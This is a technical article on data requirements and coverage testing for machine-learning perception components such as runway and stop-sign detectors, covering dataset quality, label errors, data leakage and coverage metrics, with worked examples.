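| Along-track distance to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (148 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw (nose left or right of the runway heading) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |

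At its far end, the cone is about 780 m wide and spans heights from 213 to 369 m. Its near end conflicts with another part of the ODD, which requires the whole runway to be visible. Cappi and colleagues place the aiming point 300 m beyond the start of the runway, so an aircraft 148 m from that point has already passed the start, and its forward camera can't show the whole runway. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes the makers' revised dataset, which measures distance from the start of the runway and ends the approach 280 m before it.

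Data requirements have to describe images, so engineers project the cone into the picture. For each runway corner, one matrix converts its position on the ground into a position relative to the camera. A second matrix, which contains the focal length, converts that into pixels. For a point at distance d straight ahead and x metres to the side, the result is

u = f · x / d

where u is the number of pixels from the image centre and f is the focal length in pixels. The images in LARD 2.0 have 1,024 pixels across a 60° view, so f is about 887. A runway 45 m wide is then about 142 pixels wide from 280 m away, but only 7 pixels wide from 6 km. In this way, a range of distances becomes a range of box sizes.

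The pitch range determines how high or low the runway can appear in the image. If the runway lies 3° below the horizontal, it appears 3° below the image centre when the nose is level and 5° above it when the nose points 8° down. So no image taken from inside the cone should show the runway at the very top or bottom.

Geometry does not cover everything, so Cappi and colleagues also sort the features experts notice in a landing image by importance. A runway's four-sided shape and main markings are essential. Tyre marks and a control tower help but may be absent, and the colour of the surrounding vegetation should make no difference. A detector that relies on tyre marks could miss a new runway, so the data should include runways without them.

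### The four data quality requirements

Cappi and colleagues then state four data quality requirements, with definitions from the draft of the planned aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983.

| Requirement | Draft definition, in short | What they checked | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source is appropriate for the purpose and can supply data of the specified quality | Google Earth Studio accepts positions in the cone and produces high-quality images | Whether synthetic images match real ones |
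| Completeness | How far the dataset covers the ODD "according to the specified criteria" | Aircraft positions spread through the cone; airports on a world map | Numerical criteria for enough coverage |
| Representativeness | The data cover each parameter's full range and follow its specified distribution | Positions, shapes and sizes of runways in training and test images | A specified distribution to compare them with |
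| Accuracy | Labels are faithful to the real value and unambiguous | Software projects the corners automatically; no synthetic image has a hidden corner | An independent measurement of label error |

The first gap is the most serious because a dataset could fully meet the other three requirements and still misrepresent the world outside the cockpit. Cappi and colleagues write that accepting synthetic images needs a rationale and a verification activity, but they leave both to future work.

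### Whether the source is suitable

Later experiments give partial evidence on synthetic images. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of detector on images from different sources and tested it on real images from eight airports that were in none of the training sets. The scores are average precision out of 100, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

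| Training images | Real images by day | Real images by night |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 synthetic, half of them at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

By day, the synthetic images were almost as useful as the real ones, and using both was better than using either alone. The comparison favours the synthetic set because it was ten times larger and covered 199 airports instead of 19. The network had also been pretrained on ordinary photographs. At night, synthetic data helped greatly, but the score stayed far below the daytime one, so synthetic night images don't establish that a detector is ready for real nights.

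The result applies to X-Plane 12, the flight simulator that Chigot and colleagues used, but not to Google Earth. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on images from five generators, including X-Plane, and tested each detector on all five. The detector trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the rest, while the one trained on Google Earth transferred best to the other generators' images. All the test images were synthetic, so the tests show how much the generators differ from one another but not which is closest to reality.

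A more direct check would compare real frames with rendered copies of them. LARD 2.0 can render images from a list of aircraft positions taken from an outside recording, so engineers could reproduce a real landing frame by frame and run the detector on both versions. They could then write a numerical requirement, such as a maximum difference in recall between the real and rendered frames.

### Whether the labels are right

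Cappi and colleagues consider the accuracy requirement met because software projects the runway corners into each synthetic image. The projection is exact, but the resulting labels are only as accurate as the corner coordinates. Bougacha and colleagues took their coordinates from an open worldwide database and found that they were usually a few metres off, and sometimes more after repainting or where satellite images were misaligned. They corrected the coordinates separately for each generator, using a second trained detector to find the corners in views from directly above. The labels now depend on that detector, so its errors need checking too.

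The importance of an error of a few metres depends on the model requirement. If a label is 3 m too far to one side of a 45 m runway, a detector that boxes the runway perfectly has an IoU of 0.875 with the label, so a test with a threshold of 0.5 would not reveal the mistake. But the later stages calculate the aircraft's position from the corners, where a sideways error of 3 m could become a position error of 3 m.

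Human labels have different faults, mostly omissions. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, and found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. They split the question "Is this a pedestrian?" into whether the object was a real human and what it was doing, and asked 11 people each part. They used the share who agreed as a "soft label", a probability instead of a yes or no. Drawing and checking each box took nearly four minutes of human work.

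*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to all object classes and four datasets, two of them recorded from cars. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original labels. The loose count includes any object with a probability above 50% of belonging to a class. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 80%.

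| Error | KITTI, loose | KITTI, strict | Cityscapes, loose | Cityscapes, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| Misplaced box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The gap between 57.4% and 2.4% is partly a matter of definition. KITTI's makers marked some regions "don't care" and deliberately left objects there unlabelled, and many of the other missing objects are small. Without a written requirement covering minimum object size and these regions, nobody can determine which omissions are errors.

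Missing labels distort both the measured recall and the count of false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 pedestrians are visible but only 820 have labels, and a network finds 760 of the labeled pedestrians and 60 of the unlabeled ones. Its measured recall is 760/820, or 93%, although it found only 82% of all the pedestrians. The 60 correct detections without labels count as false alarms.

Penquitt and colleagues measured the effect on real detectors. One trained on KITTI's original labels scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the corrected ones, which include the "don't care" regions it had learned to ignore. A general-purpose detector without that training rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first on KITTI, although the paper describes the ranking of detectors as largely stable across datasets.

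A confident false alarm is the usual sign of a missing label, and ranking false alarms by the detector's confidence was the best automatic method in the 2026 tests. At its best setting on Cityscapes, it found 44% of the label errors, but 72% of the boxes it flagged were not errors. In the 2025 study, even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors. These tools are useful for repairing a dataset, but a clean result from one of them is weak evidence that the labels are right. Stronger evidence requires people to search a random sample of whole images, because inspecting existing boxes can't reveal an object that was never labelled.

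### Whether the data cover the domain

To check completeness, Cappi and colleagues plotted the aircraft positions and saw that the training images filled the cone. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) later compared each image's recorded position and angles with the six ranges and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) were inside the cone.

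Both findings can be true, since some points can fill a cone while others fall outside it. The draft standard calls for traceability in both directions, so every part of the ODD should have data and every image should belong to the ODD. The plot covered only the first direction, although checking the second takes just a few lines of code.

Images outside the ODD are most harmful in a test set, where they change the score without representing permitted operation, but they can help in training. Bougacha and colleagues defined a band just outside the cone and trained one detector with the runways in that band labelled and another without those labels. In testing, the first detector found 95% of the band's runways and the second found 57%. On the strict ODD, the first scored lower (0.63 against 0.70) because its correct detections in the band counted as false alarms. Engineers can keep such images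 if each one has a flag showing which side of the boundary it is on.

The number of images is also a poor measure of variety. The 7,868 images inside the cone show only 27 runways, about 290 images for each. LARD 2.0 instead takes 30 views of each runway from each generator, at 260 airports. Even full coverage of every parameter does not show how many combinations of parameters are covered.

### Narrowing the domain to fit the data

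If data are missing, engineers can gather more or remove the uncovered conditions from the ODD. The LARD team narrowed its ODD several times. An object detector can't determine which of two parallel runways the pilot has chosen, so the ODD allows the aircraft to be inside only one runway's cone. That runway must be fully visible and have the standard pattern of stripes at its start. Google Earth Studio could not simulate bad weather or realistic nights, so the team limited the ODD to clear daylight.

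Dropping a condition from the data is sound only if the system also stops operating in that condition, as with heavy rain for a car. Cappi and colleagues say that such restrictions must go back to the system level for negotiation, where engineers can examine the consequences. Suppose two parallel runways are 300 m apart. An aircraft lined up with one is also within 4° of the other until it is about 4.3 km away, so the system would be unavailable for the first 1.3 km of the approach. The pilots or another system would have to cover that stretch.

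The system must also recognise when it has left the narrower domain. Dario and colleagues built a monitor that compares the aircraft's position and angles with the cone, assuming that satellite navigation and motion sensors supply them. It can't check for clear daylight, because LARD's records contain no weather or lighting conditions. Full visibility is even harder to check, because a patch of cloud over the runway would not appear in the position data. The system can't enforce these parts of the restriction until something detects the conditions.

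Finally, the remaining domain has to be useful. Bougacha and colleagues note that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, whereas the first LARD covered only single-runway airports. The written ODD was wider, because it allowed a second runway in view as long as the aircraft was outside that runway's cone. The team had no data for that part of the ODD and should have either removed it or supplied images.

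Cappi and colleagues later connected their generator to Microsoft Flight Simulator, which can produce bad weather, and called the daylight restriction obsolete, although LARD 2.0 kept it. A tool that can produce fog images makes it possible to widen the ODD, but the restriction has to stay until those images exist and have passed the same checks.

### Whether the distribution is right

Representativeness requires a specified distribution for each parameter. Cappi and colleagues had no such distributions, so they treated the test set as representative of the ODD and compared the training set with it. The position, shape and size of the runway were similar in both sets, but this was almost inevitable because the same generator had produced nearly all the images. The comparison also showed that images in which the runway appears large, as it does just before landing, are scarce, and that in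 the real images the runway sits slightly towards the bottom right because of where the cockpit cameras were.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, offers numerical tests for gathered data. It examines networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Their inputs are a few numbers, such as distance and bearing, so they are not perception components, but the tests work for any measurable parameter, including the distance to a runway.

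Engineers first decide what the distribution should be. Stefani and colleagues prefer real operational data, then reference simulations, then a physical argument and finally expert judgement, with the reason recorded in each case. They then divide the parameter's range into k bins. Let pᵢ be the share that the target distribution gives to bin i, Oᵢ the number of samples found there, n the total number of samples and qᵢ = Oᵢ / n the observed share. The chi-squared statistic is

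χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n pᵢ)² / (n pᵢ)

If χ² exceeds a critical value that depends on the number of bins, the test rejects the claim that the data follow the target. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much information is lost when the observed distribution stands in for the target:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

An empty bin would make D infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a tiny share of one in a million. Cramér's V removes the sample size from chi-squared:

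V = √(χ² / n)

A small example shows how the three behave. Suppose the requirement calls for equal numbers of runway images in four distance bands. One dataset has 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% of its images in these bands, and another has 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With four bands, the critical value at the usual 5% level is 7.81.

| | 26 / 25 / 25 / 24% | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10% |
|---|---|---|
| χ² with 1,000 images | 0.8 (accept) | 200 (reject) |
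| χ² with 2 million images | 1,600 (reject) | 400,000 (reject) |
| D, at any size | 0.0004 | 0.12 |
| V, at any size | 0.03 | 0.45 |

For fixed percentages, χ² grows in proportion to n while the critical value stays the same. The nearly even dataset fails once it has about 10,000 images, although an imbalance of one percentage point is unlikely to matter. The reverse error occurs in small datasets. A lopsided set of 30 images, split 12, 9, 6 and 3, passes with a χ² of 6.0. The test measures how confidently one can detect a difference, but not its size, which an engineer needs to know.

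Stefani and colleagues saw this with 1.97 million rows of simulation data. The time remaining until the two aircraft were closest was almost perfectly uniform, as intended, but the chi-squared test rejected uniformity at every number of bins they tried. They therefore used the other two measures. The table shows some of their results.

| Parameter | Bins with data | D | V, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
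| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Distance to the other aircraft | 100% | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Relative altitude | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Relative heading | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 |

Relative altitude shows why filling the bins is not enough. The data reached 90% of the bins, but most of it was within 500 feet of level, while the target spread it over 2,800 feet in each direction. A failed test like this may mean that the specification needs correcting, because the target was an expert's assumption and Stefani and colleagues say that realistic encounters do cluster at small differences in altitude.

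They rate a divergence below 0.05 as excellent and one of 0.5 or more as a failure. For V, the limits are 0.1 and 0.4. They adapted these thresholds from general statistical conventions, and the European aviation regulator prescribes none. The two scales also don't match, so the lopsided dataset in the example above is "good" by its divergence of 0.12 but a failure by its V of 0.45.

The published V values should also be treated with caution. For small mismatches, V is close to √(2D), so the distance to the other aircraft should have a V of about 0.2, ten times the published figure. The discrepancy would be explained if the calculation had also divided χ² by its 99 degrees of freedom (100 bins minus one), which the paper's discussion mentions but its formula omits. With the formula as printed, relative altitude and the rate of climb would fail on V too, and much of the apparent disagreement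 between the two measures would disappear.

Each of these tests checks one parameter at a time. LARD 2.0 draws positions and angles at random within their ranges, so every parameter could match its target while the combinations differ from those in real landings, where pilots correct their heading as they drift. Recorded flights would be a better source for the joint distribution.

### Whether the sets are separate

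The four LARD requirements do not cover the separation of training and test data, which ISO/PAS 8800 includes as "independence". If information from the test set reaches training, a problem called data leakage, the test partly measures what the model has memorized.

The usual cause is a random split. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at one carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. One engineer had pooled the images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. If those images are successive video frames, 91% of the validation frames have an almost identical adjacent frame in the training set, taken a fraction of a second earlier or later.

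Splitting by recording is not enough when vehicles return to the same streets. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) compares driving models on a standard split and on one that keeps training and test locations apart. With separate locations, the overlap between predicted and true walkways fell by more than half, and that for lane centrelines fell to about a third. Some models trained on the standard split predicted stretches of road that no camera could see. Two of these models used only the current frame, so they must have learned the road from training drives through the same place, not from earlier frames.

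The engineers whom Babu and colleagues interviewed usually suspected data leakage when a score looked "too good to be true", for example in conditions with few training examples. They also compared images by similarity and grouped them by GPS position. One engineer described recordings of the same road in opposite directions, which a similarity check would miss but grouping by GPS position would catch. Another pointed out that repeatedly re-splitting the data leaves no untouched test set. Those who had met leakage in industry said that they caught it in pilot work, long before production, but interviews would not reveal leakage that nobody noticed.

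Dario and colleagues split the LARD training data by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 for validation. LARD 2.0 splits by airport, which is safer because runways at one airport share their surroundings. With either split, the number of places limits what a test can reveal. If a detector fails on one runway in ten, a sample of five runways has a 59% chance of containing none of those runways, even if the five supply 1,458 images. With the 79 runways in LARD's synthetic test set, the chance is below 0.1%.

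The right separation between training and test data also depends on the ODD. A shuttle that drives one fixed route will pass the same buildings every day, so its test data should come from that route, recorded on different days from the training data. A car that may drive anywhere in a country needs test data from places that don't appear in its training data.

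## Using coverage in place of completeness

No dataset can contain every image that its ODD permits, so engineers need to replace the requirement for completeness with something they can count. In 2017 Salay and colleagues proposed using input coverage, a measure from software testing. It is the share of defined classes of input, or of their combinations, that a dataset contains. An assessor can check this share exactly, but its value as evidence depends on whether images behave like the inputs of an ordinary program.

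### How testers choose a finite set of tests

A program that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, so testers can try only a few of them. Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists four ways to choose which: analysing the requirements, forming equivalence classes, testing boundary values and guessing where errors are likely. Salay and Czarnecki consider these methods applicable to a trained component that has a partial specification. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 now calls for a suitable combination of them for AI components.

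An equivalence class is a set of inputs that the program should treat alike. If a warning must sound above 50 km/h, speeds up to 50 form one class and higher speeds form another, and the tester picks one from each. Boundary values are the speeds at or next to the limit, such as 50 and 51, where a programmer may have typed the wrong comparison sign. In error guessing, the tester relies on experience and might try a negative speed.

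When a program has several inputs, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Pairwise testing covers every pair of settings instead of every full combination. Three on-off switches have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair: all off, and each of the three ways to have exactly two switches on. The method relies on the assumption that most faults appear whenever one or two inputs have particular values, whatever the others are.

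In dataset coverage, conditions such as rain and fog serve as the inputs, and each image counts as a test. Salay and Czarnecki apply coverage to the whole dataset, including the training images, and ask for denser coverage where the risk is higher.

### Projection coverage

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, turned pairwise testing into a score for datasets. Engineers define n conditions, each with a few values, and choose a small number k. For every choice of k conditions, each combination of their values forms a cell. The k-projection coverage is

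coverage = Σ min(N(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c)

where both sums run over all possible cells c, N(c) is the number of images in the cell and w(c) is the number required. To find w(c), engineers give every value a weight and multiply the weights of the values that make up the cell. Images beyond the required number add nothing.

In an example from Cheng and colleagues, three conditions can each be 0, 1 or 2, and the dataset has six images. Three images have the values (2, 0, 2), two have (1, 1, 1) and one has (0, 2, 0). The table shows the coverage for two choices of weight.

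| k | Cells | Coverage if every weight is 1 | Coverage if every weight is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single values) | 9 | 9/9 = 100% | 15/18 = 83% |
| 2 (pairs) | 27 | 9/27 = 33% | 18/108 = 17% |
| 3 (full combinations) | 27 | 3/27 = 11% | 6/216 = 3% |

With a weight of 2, each single value needs two images, so each condition needs six. The dataset supplies five, because the third copy of (2, 0, 2) doesn't count. Each pair of values needs 2 × 2 = 4 images, so each of the three pairs of conditions needs 36, of which the dataset supplies six. Coverage for the same six images ranges from 3% to 100% depending on k and the weights, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without them.

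The advantage of a small k grows with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions with three values each have 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 combinations but only 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairwise cells. Covering those cells can take far fewer than 1,710 images, since each image fills 190 of them. For triples, Cheng and colleagues print 10,260 cells, but the correct number is 1,140 × 27 = 30,780, because three conditions with three values each have 27 combinations, not nine. (They also print 1/13 for a weighted version of the six-image example, but their sum gives 5/75, or 1/15.)

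Cheng and colleagues built a tool that proposes whichever combination of conditions would fill the most empty cells, and a driving simulator then produces the image. They tried it on data for a detector of cars ahead, with six conditions: weather, the curve of the lane, the number of lanes, the lane in use, whether there is a car in front, and whether there is an oncoming car. The tool added six images to the initial five and reached full pairwise coverage.

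Those eleven images fill all 69 possible pairwise cells, so the dataset has a coverage of 100%. (The tool leaves out the cell for a car in the second lane of a one-lane road, which is impossible.) But the six conditions have 72 possible full combinations, and at least 61 of them have no image. Eleven images are also far too few to estimate how often a detector fails.

### Counting the stop-sign conditions

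The six conditions in Hawkins's stop-sign example have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 values. The second column of the table gives the number of cells for these conditions alone, and the third adds the 43 sign classes as a seventh condition.

| What the dataset must contain | Six conditions | With 43 sign classes |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 21 | 64 |
| Every pair | 183 | 1,086 |
| Every triple | 847 | 8,716 |
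| Every full combination | 1,728 | 74,304 |

Under data requirement DR5, the dataset must include samples for "each viable combination" of the conditions, and Hawkins explains that completeness concerns the samples for all classes. That corresponds to the bottom right cell of the table. The developers collected about 52,000 images, too few to cover all 74,304 combinations even if each image showed a different one.

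The dataset could meet the requirement if engineers interpret "viable" narrowly enough. If they rule out sun glare in high fog, 60,372 combinations remain, still more than the number of images. If they also rule it out in medium fog, 46,440 remain, and there are enough images to make the requirement possible to meet. The list of excluded combinations therefore needs the same scrutiny as the data, and each exclusion needs a recorded reason.

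The only shortfall Hawkins reports is a lack of images with heavy rain, which is a gap in a single value rather than a combination. A dataset could contain many images with heavy rain, many with fog and many with damaged signs, but none of a damaged sign in both heavy rain and fog. To support DR5, the developers would have to count combinations separately in the training, internal test and verification data, because an image in one set does not add to the coverage of the others.

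Pairwise coverage would be easy to achieve. The 16 combinations of rain and fog need at least 16 images, and a standard arrangement from combinatorial testing includes all 183 pairs in 25 images. But the case that Hawkins's experts identified as hard, an obscured sign in fog and low light, combines three conditions. Pairwise coverage guarantees an image of each pair of these conditions, but not of all three together. Guaranteeing all three requires three-way coverage (k = 3), which needs at least 64 images per sign class because rain, fog and glare alone have 64 combinations.

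The guarantee also depends on how engineers divide the conditions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, makes this point about its own test conditions. If the stop-sign team merged rain and fog into one condition called "weather", with 16 values, the number of pairwise cells would rise from 183 to 271. Full pairwise coverage would then include every combination of rain, fog and one other condition. Two teams could therefore each report 100% pairwise coverage of the same ODD after testing different sets of combinations.

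### Whether images in the same cell are alike

One test per class is enough only if every input in the class leads to the same result. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis. (This is Heather Hawkins, not Richard Hawkins, who wrote the stop-sign example.) For the speed warning, an engineer can confirm it by reading the code and seeing that 60 and 90 km/h lead to the same branch. A trained network has no such branch for fog, so it might detect a sign in front of a dark hedge and miss the same sign against a pale sky, even though both images belong to the same cell.

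Boundary-value tests are somewhat less useful for networks for the same reason. They suit a program because its behaviour changes at limits written into its code, but a network's performance usually declines gradually, from a point that nobody chose. Images of signs at exactly 80 m test the edge of the safety requirement, but recall may start to fall at 55 m.

In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) accept that experts can only guess at the classes. They call each class a "believed equivalence", which holds as long as all its test cases so far have given the same result. Experts might expect a detector to find the car ahead on any straight road in sunshine. If the detector then misses a white car on a snow-covered road, engineers can repair it or split the class, for example by adding snow as a condition.

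Splitting a class makes the description more accurate but doesn't make the car safer. The detector still misses white vehicles on snow, so the engineers must also improve the detector, exclude snow from the ODD, or add another safeguard.

Splitting a value can also undo a claim of full coverage. Suppose the stop-sign dataset covers all 183 pairs, and a test reveals that the detector detects signs half hidden by leaves but not signs half hidden by snow. Splitting the half-hidden value into leaves and snow raises the number of pairs to 201. If all the earlier images of half-hidden signs showed leaves, the image that revealed the problem covers only 5 of the 18 new pairs, and coverage drops to 188/201, or 94%.

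Cheng and Yan tested how often classes need splitting on a network that keeps a car in its lane. The network takes six numbers as input, including sideways speed and distance from the lane centre, and the range of each began as a single class. The software had split the range of sideways speeds into 28 intervals after 1,000 test cases and 41 after 80,000. By then, the other five inputs had 22, 18, 15, 16 and 3 intervals. That makes about 11.7 million possible combinations of one interval per input, so 80,000 test cases could cover less than 1% of them.

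This network is a controller, not a perception component, and "the same result" meant the same one of five steering categories. Even a perfect controller would have needed many splits, because it has to steer differently in different positions. The intervals also depended on the order in which the software processed the inputs. The experiment therefore illustrates how quickly classes multiply, but the number of classes is not a count of faults.

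However finely engineers split a detector's input images, the resulting classes are unlikely to be uniform. The stop-sign requirement allows the network to miss 5% of frames. If misses were independent, a class of 50 images would have a 92% chance of containing at least one miss, and engineers would have to keep splitting until almost every class held a single image.

It makes more sense to treat a cell as a group of images with its own recall, and to require enough images to measure that recall. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, point out that a single image satisfies a cell even when the situation is critical. To show with 95% confidence that recall in a cell is at least 0.95, a tester needs 59 independent images with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The weights in the formula can set such a requirement. For example,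 if every value has a weight of 8, every pair needs 64 images.

At 59 images per cell, covering the stop-sign pairs takes at least 16 × 59 = 944 images. Covering all 1,728 combinations takes 101,952 images of stop signs alone, almost twice as many as the developers had for all 43 classes. Engineers can therefore measure performance for pairs of conditions, but for most full combinations they have to infer it.

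### Conditions that nobody listed

Coverage can only measure gaps in conditions that someone has listed. Sahu and Carlan examined RailSem19, a public collection of 8,500 images taken from trains and trams, with a network that marks the pixels showing railway track. The labels they selected formed 714 pairs, and the images covered 712 of them. The test images contained no fog, but this could not lower the score because the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy.

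The obvious remedy is to choose the list with experts. In their study of camera problems, Shahbeigi and colleagues propose asking sensor, safety and domain specialists which problems matter, how severe each can become and which ones occur together. They call for experiments where nobody knows how a problem affects the image. They build on an existing list of thirty problems, but that list leaves out unusual cases such as reflections that create ghost objects. This omission matters because a ghost pedestrian could make a car brake unnecessarily.

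Expert judgement also determines the number of cells. The problems that arise in use, such as a scratched lens or a displaced camera, have 144 combinations. The published number of 108 fits a single rule, that an impact on the vehicle always displaces the camera. The same table links scratches to obstructions, and the vehicle's dynamic settings to a displaced camera. If engineers treated those links as strict rules too, 70 combinations would remain. A dataset with exactly those 70 would cover 49%, 65% or 100% of the combinations, depending on which rules engineers accept.

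Hawkins and Alexander argue for such lists on different grounds. They propose situation coverage, the share of possible situations that a system's tests include. A situation is a starting state together with rules for how things may develop, such as a road layout with other cars that react to the vehicle. Their example is overtaking an unusually wide vehicle. If no requirement mentions this manoeuvre and no part of the program deals with it, tests derived from the requirements or the code will not include it, but tests derived from a list of road users and their sizes might.

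Hawkins and Alexander add that analysts who describe the surroundings approach the problem indirectly, so they are less likely to repeat the developers' mistaken assumptions. This argument is plausible for a driving program but weaker for perception, because analysts and developers both describe images in human terms such as rain and darkness, while a network may depend on textures or compression artefacts that neither group would think of. Hawkins and Alexander also advise against relying on situation coverage alone.

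Prompts can help people think of more conditions. Sahu and Carlan describe CV-HAZOP, a method that combines a property of the scene with a guide word. For example, combining "light source intensity" with "more" helps an engineer identify overexposed objects as a hazard. An engineer who works through every property and guide word is less likely to forget fog, but the method still depends on the list of properties.

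Automated search is another option, but it only looks for unknown failures within known conditions. For example, a program that varies distance and fog can find a combination at which the detector fails, but it will not find that wet leaves on the lens cause problems unless someone has included them as a variable.

Only exposure to the real world can reveal a condition missing from the list, and rare conditions take a long time to appear. If a condition occurs on average in one drive out of 10,000, there is a 37% chance that it will not occur in 10,000 drives. For conditions that remain uncovered, Sahu and Carlan propose software that monitors the network in operation and withholds its output on unfamiliar inputs.

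### Listing the whole domain

Engineers can remove some unknown cases by restricting operation to places they can list. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) describe a runway detector for cargo aircraft that serve 65 airports. They train it on all the runways where they expect to deploy it, including those at alternate airports for diversions. These deployment runways supply 80% of the development data, and other runways supply the rest.

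Durand and colleagues call this "healthy" overfitting. Overfitting normally means that a model has learned details of its training images that won't recur, but here the aircraft will return to the same runways. As with a shuttle on a fixed route, the test images should come from the listed places but be recorded on different trips from the training images. An assessor can require them to include every runway.

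The published data may not meet that requirement. The certification set has 3,488 real images from nine flights, so if each flight ended in a single landing, it covers at most nine of the 65 airports. Good results on those nine would be weak evidence of how the component performs on a runway with faded markings at another airport. But because the list is finite, the engineers can name the missing runways and collect images of them.

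A list of runways does not cover every image the network may receive, because snow, low sun, repainted markings and parked machinery can change the appearance of a runway it has learned. For these conditions, Durand and colleagues describe the domain by measurable quantities and search it for failures. In their demonstration, the search varied the distance to the runway and the angle of approach, and concentrated tests where they would reveal most about the boundary between success and failure.

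The search was deliberately stopped after 33 rounds. By then, the detector's estimated probability of failure was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the permitted 10⁻⁴. One suggested remedy is to switch the detector on only within 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) of the runway. Under the assumed distribution of distances, about 18% of the domain lies beyond that point, but more than 98% of the failures would have to lie there for the remedy to work. The engineers would have to confirm this with a new search of the smaller domain, and something else would have to guide the aircraft until the detector switches on.

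A shuttle operator could likewise list every stop sign and crossing on the route, but would have to keep the list current, because temporary roadworks can add a sign. Nobody can compile such a list for a car that may drive anywhere in a country.

### Whether more coverage finds more faults

Sahu and Carlan tested whether filling gaps in a dataset reveals a network's weaknesses. They borrowed from defect-based testing, in which a good test can expose a suspected defect. Engineers choose a measure of data quality, add images where the dataset falls short, and check whether the network's score drops. For the stop signs, they used a public German dataset that also has 43 classes. The railway score is the intersection over union (IoU) of predicted and labelled pixels, averaged over all classes (mIoU).

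| Component and score | Original images | Added condition | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, share missed | 3.33% | Artificial snow | 32.6% |
| Railway track, mIoU | 57.68% | Artificial fog | 43.87% |
| Railway track, mIoU | 57.89% | Random pixel noise | 4.83% (4.93% in the text) |

The share of missed stop signs rose almost tenfold, so the original result was a poor guide to performance in snow, at least artificial snow. This supports looking for missing conditions. It is weaker evidence for the coverage score, because the score was already above 99% for the railway images when Sahu and Carlan noticed that fog was missing. Random noise caused the largest drop in performance, but they added it to test the network's sensitivity, not to fill a gap in coverage.

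Their experiments also have no comparison group. Every altered image was synthetic and harder to read than its original, so some decline in performance was likely regardless of why the image was added. To show that coverage helps, an experiment would have to compare images chosen by coverage with the same number of images chosen another way.

In 2019, Hawkins and Alexander compared two ways of choosing road maps for testing a simulated car. They programmed the car to drive through a road network to a target, and put seven faults in its software, such as a halved range for detecting road markings. They described each map by three distances, each divided into six levels, which gives 216 cells. One method ran a map only if it filled an empty cell, while the other ran random maps for the same computing time.

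| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

Coverage more than doubled, but the number of faults found stayed the same. In further runs with coverage between about 38% and 68%, coverage explained only 17% of the variation in how often a run found a fault. The clearest difference was in two faults that appear only during overtaking, which the guided method found 16 percentage points more often. Its maps tended to have longer routes, with more chances to overtake, so the benefit may have come from route length rather than coverage.

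The faults in the experiment were easy to find, and about a third of the runs ended in an accident even without a seeded fault, so the software sometimes attributed an accident to a fault that had not caused it. Hawkins and Alexander reasonably expect coverage to help more with mature software and subtler faults, but their data can't confirm this.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) explains why neither method is always better. In its simplest model, a system has one fault, which causes a failure in a share q of real driving situations. If testers draw t situations at random from real driving, the chance of missing the fault is (1 − q)ᵗ. If they divide the domain into cells and only one cell contains the fault, the chance of missing it is (1 − d)ᵐ, where d is the share of situations in that cell in which the system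 fails and m is the number of tests there.

The table applies these formulas to two invented faults. The testers can run 1,000 tests, either at random or with ten in each of 100 cells.

| Fault | Share of driving in the cell | Failures within the cell | Found by ten tests per cell | Found by random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses signs in dense fog | 0.1% | 20% | 89% | 18% |
| Misses signs in ordinary city traffic | 20% | 1% | 10% | 86% |

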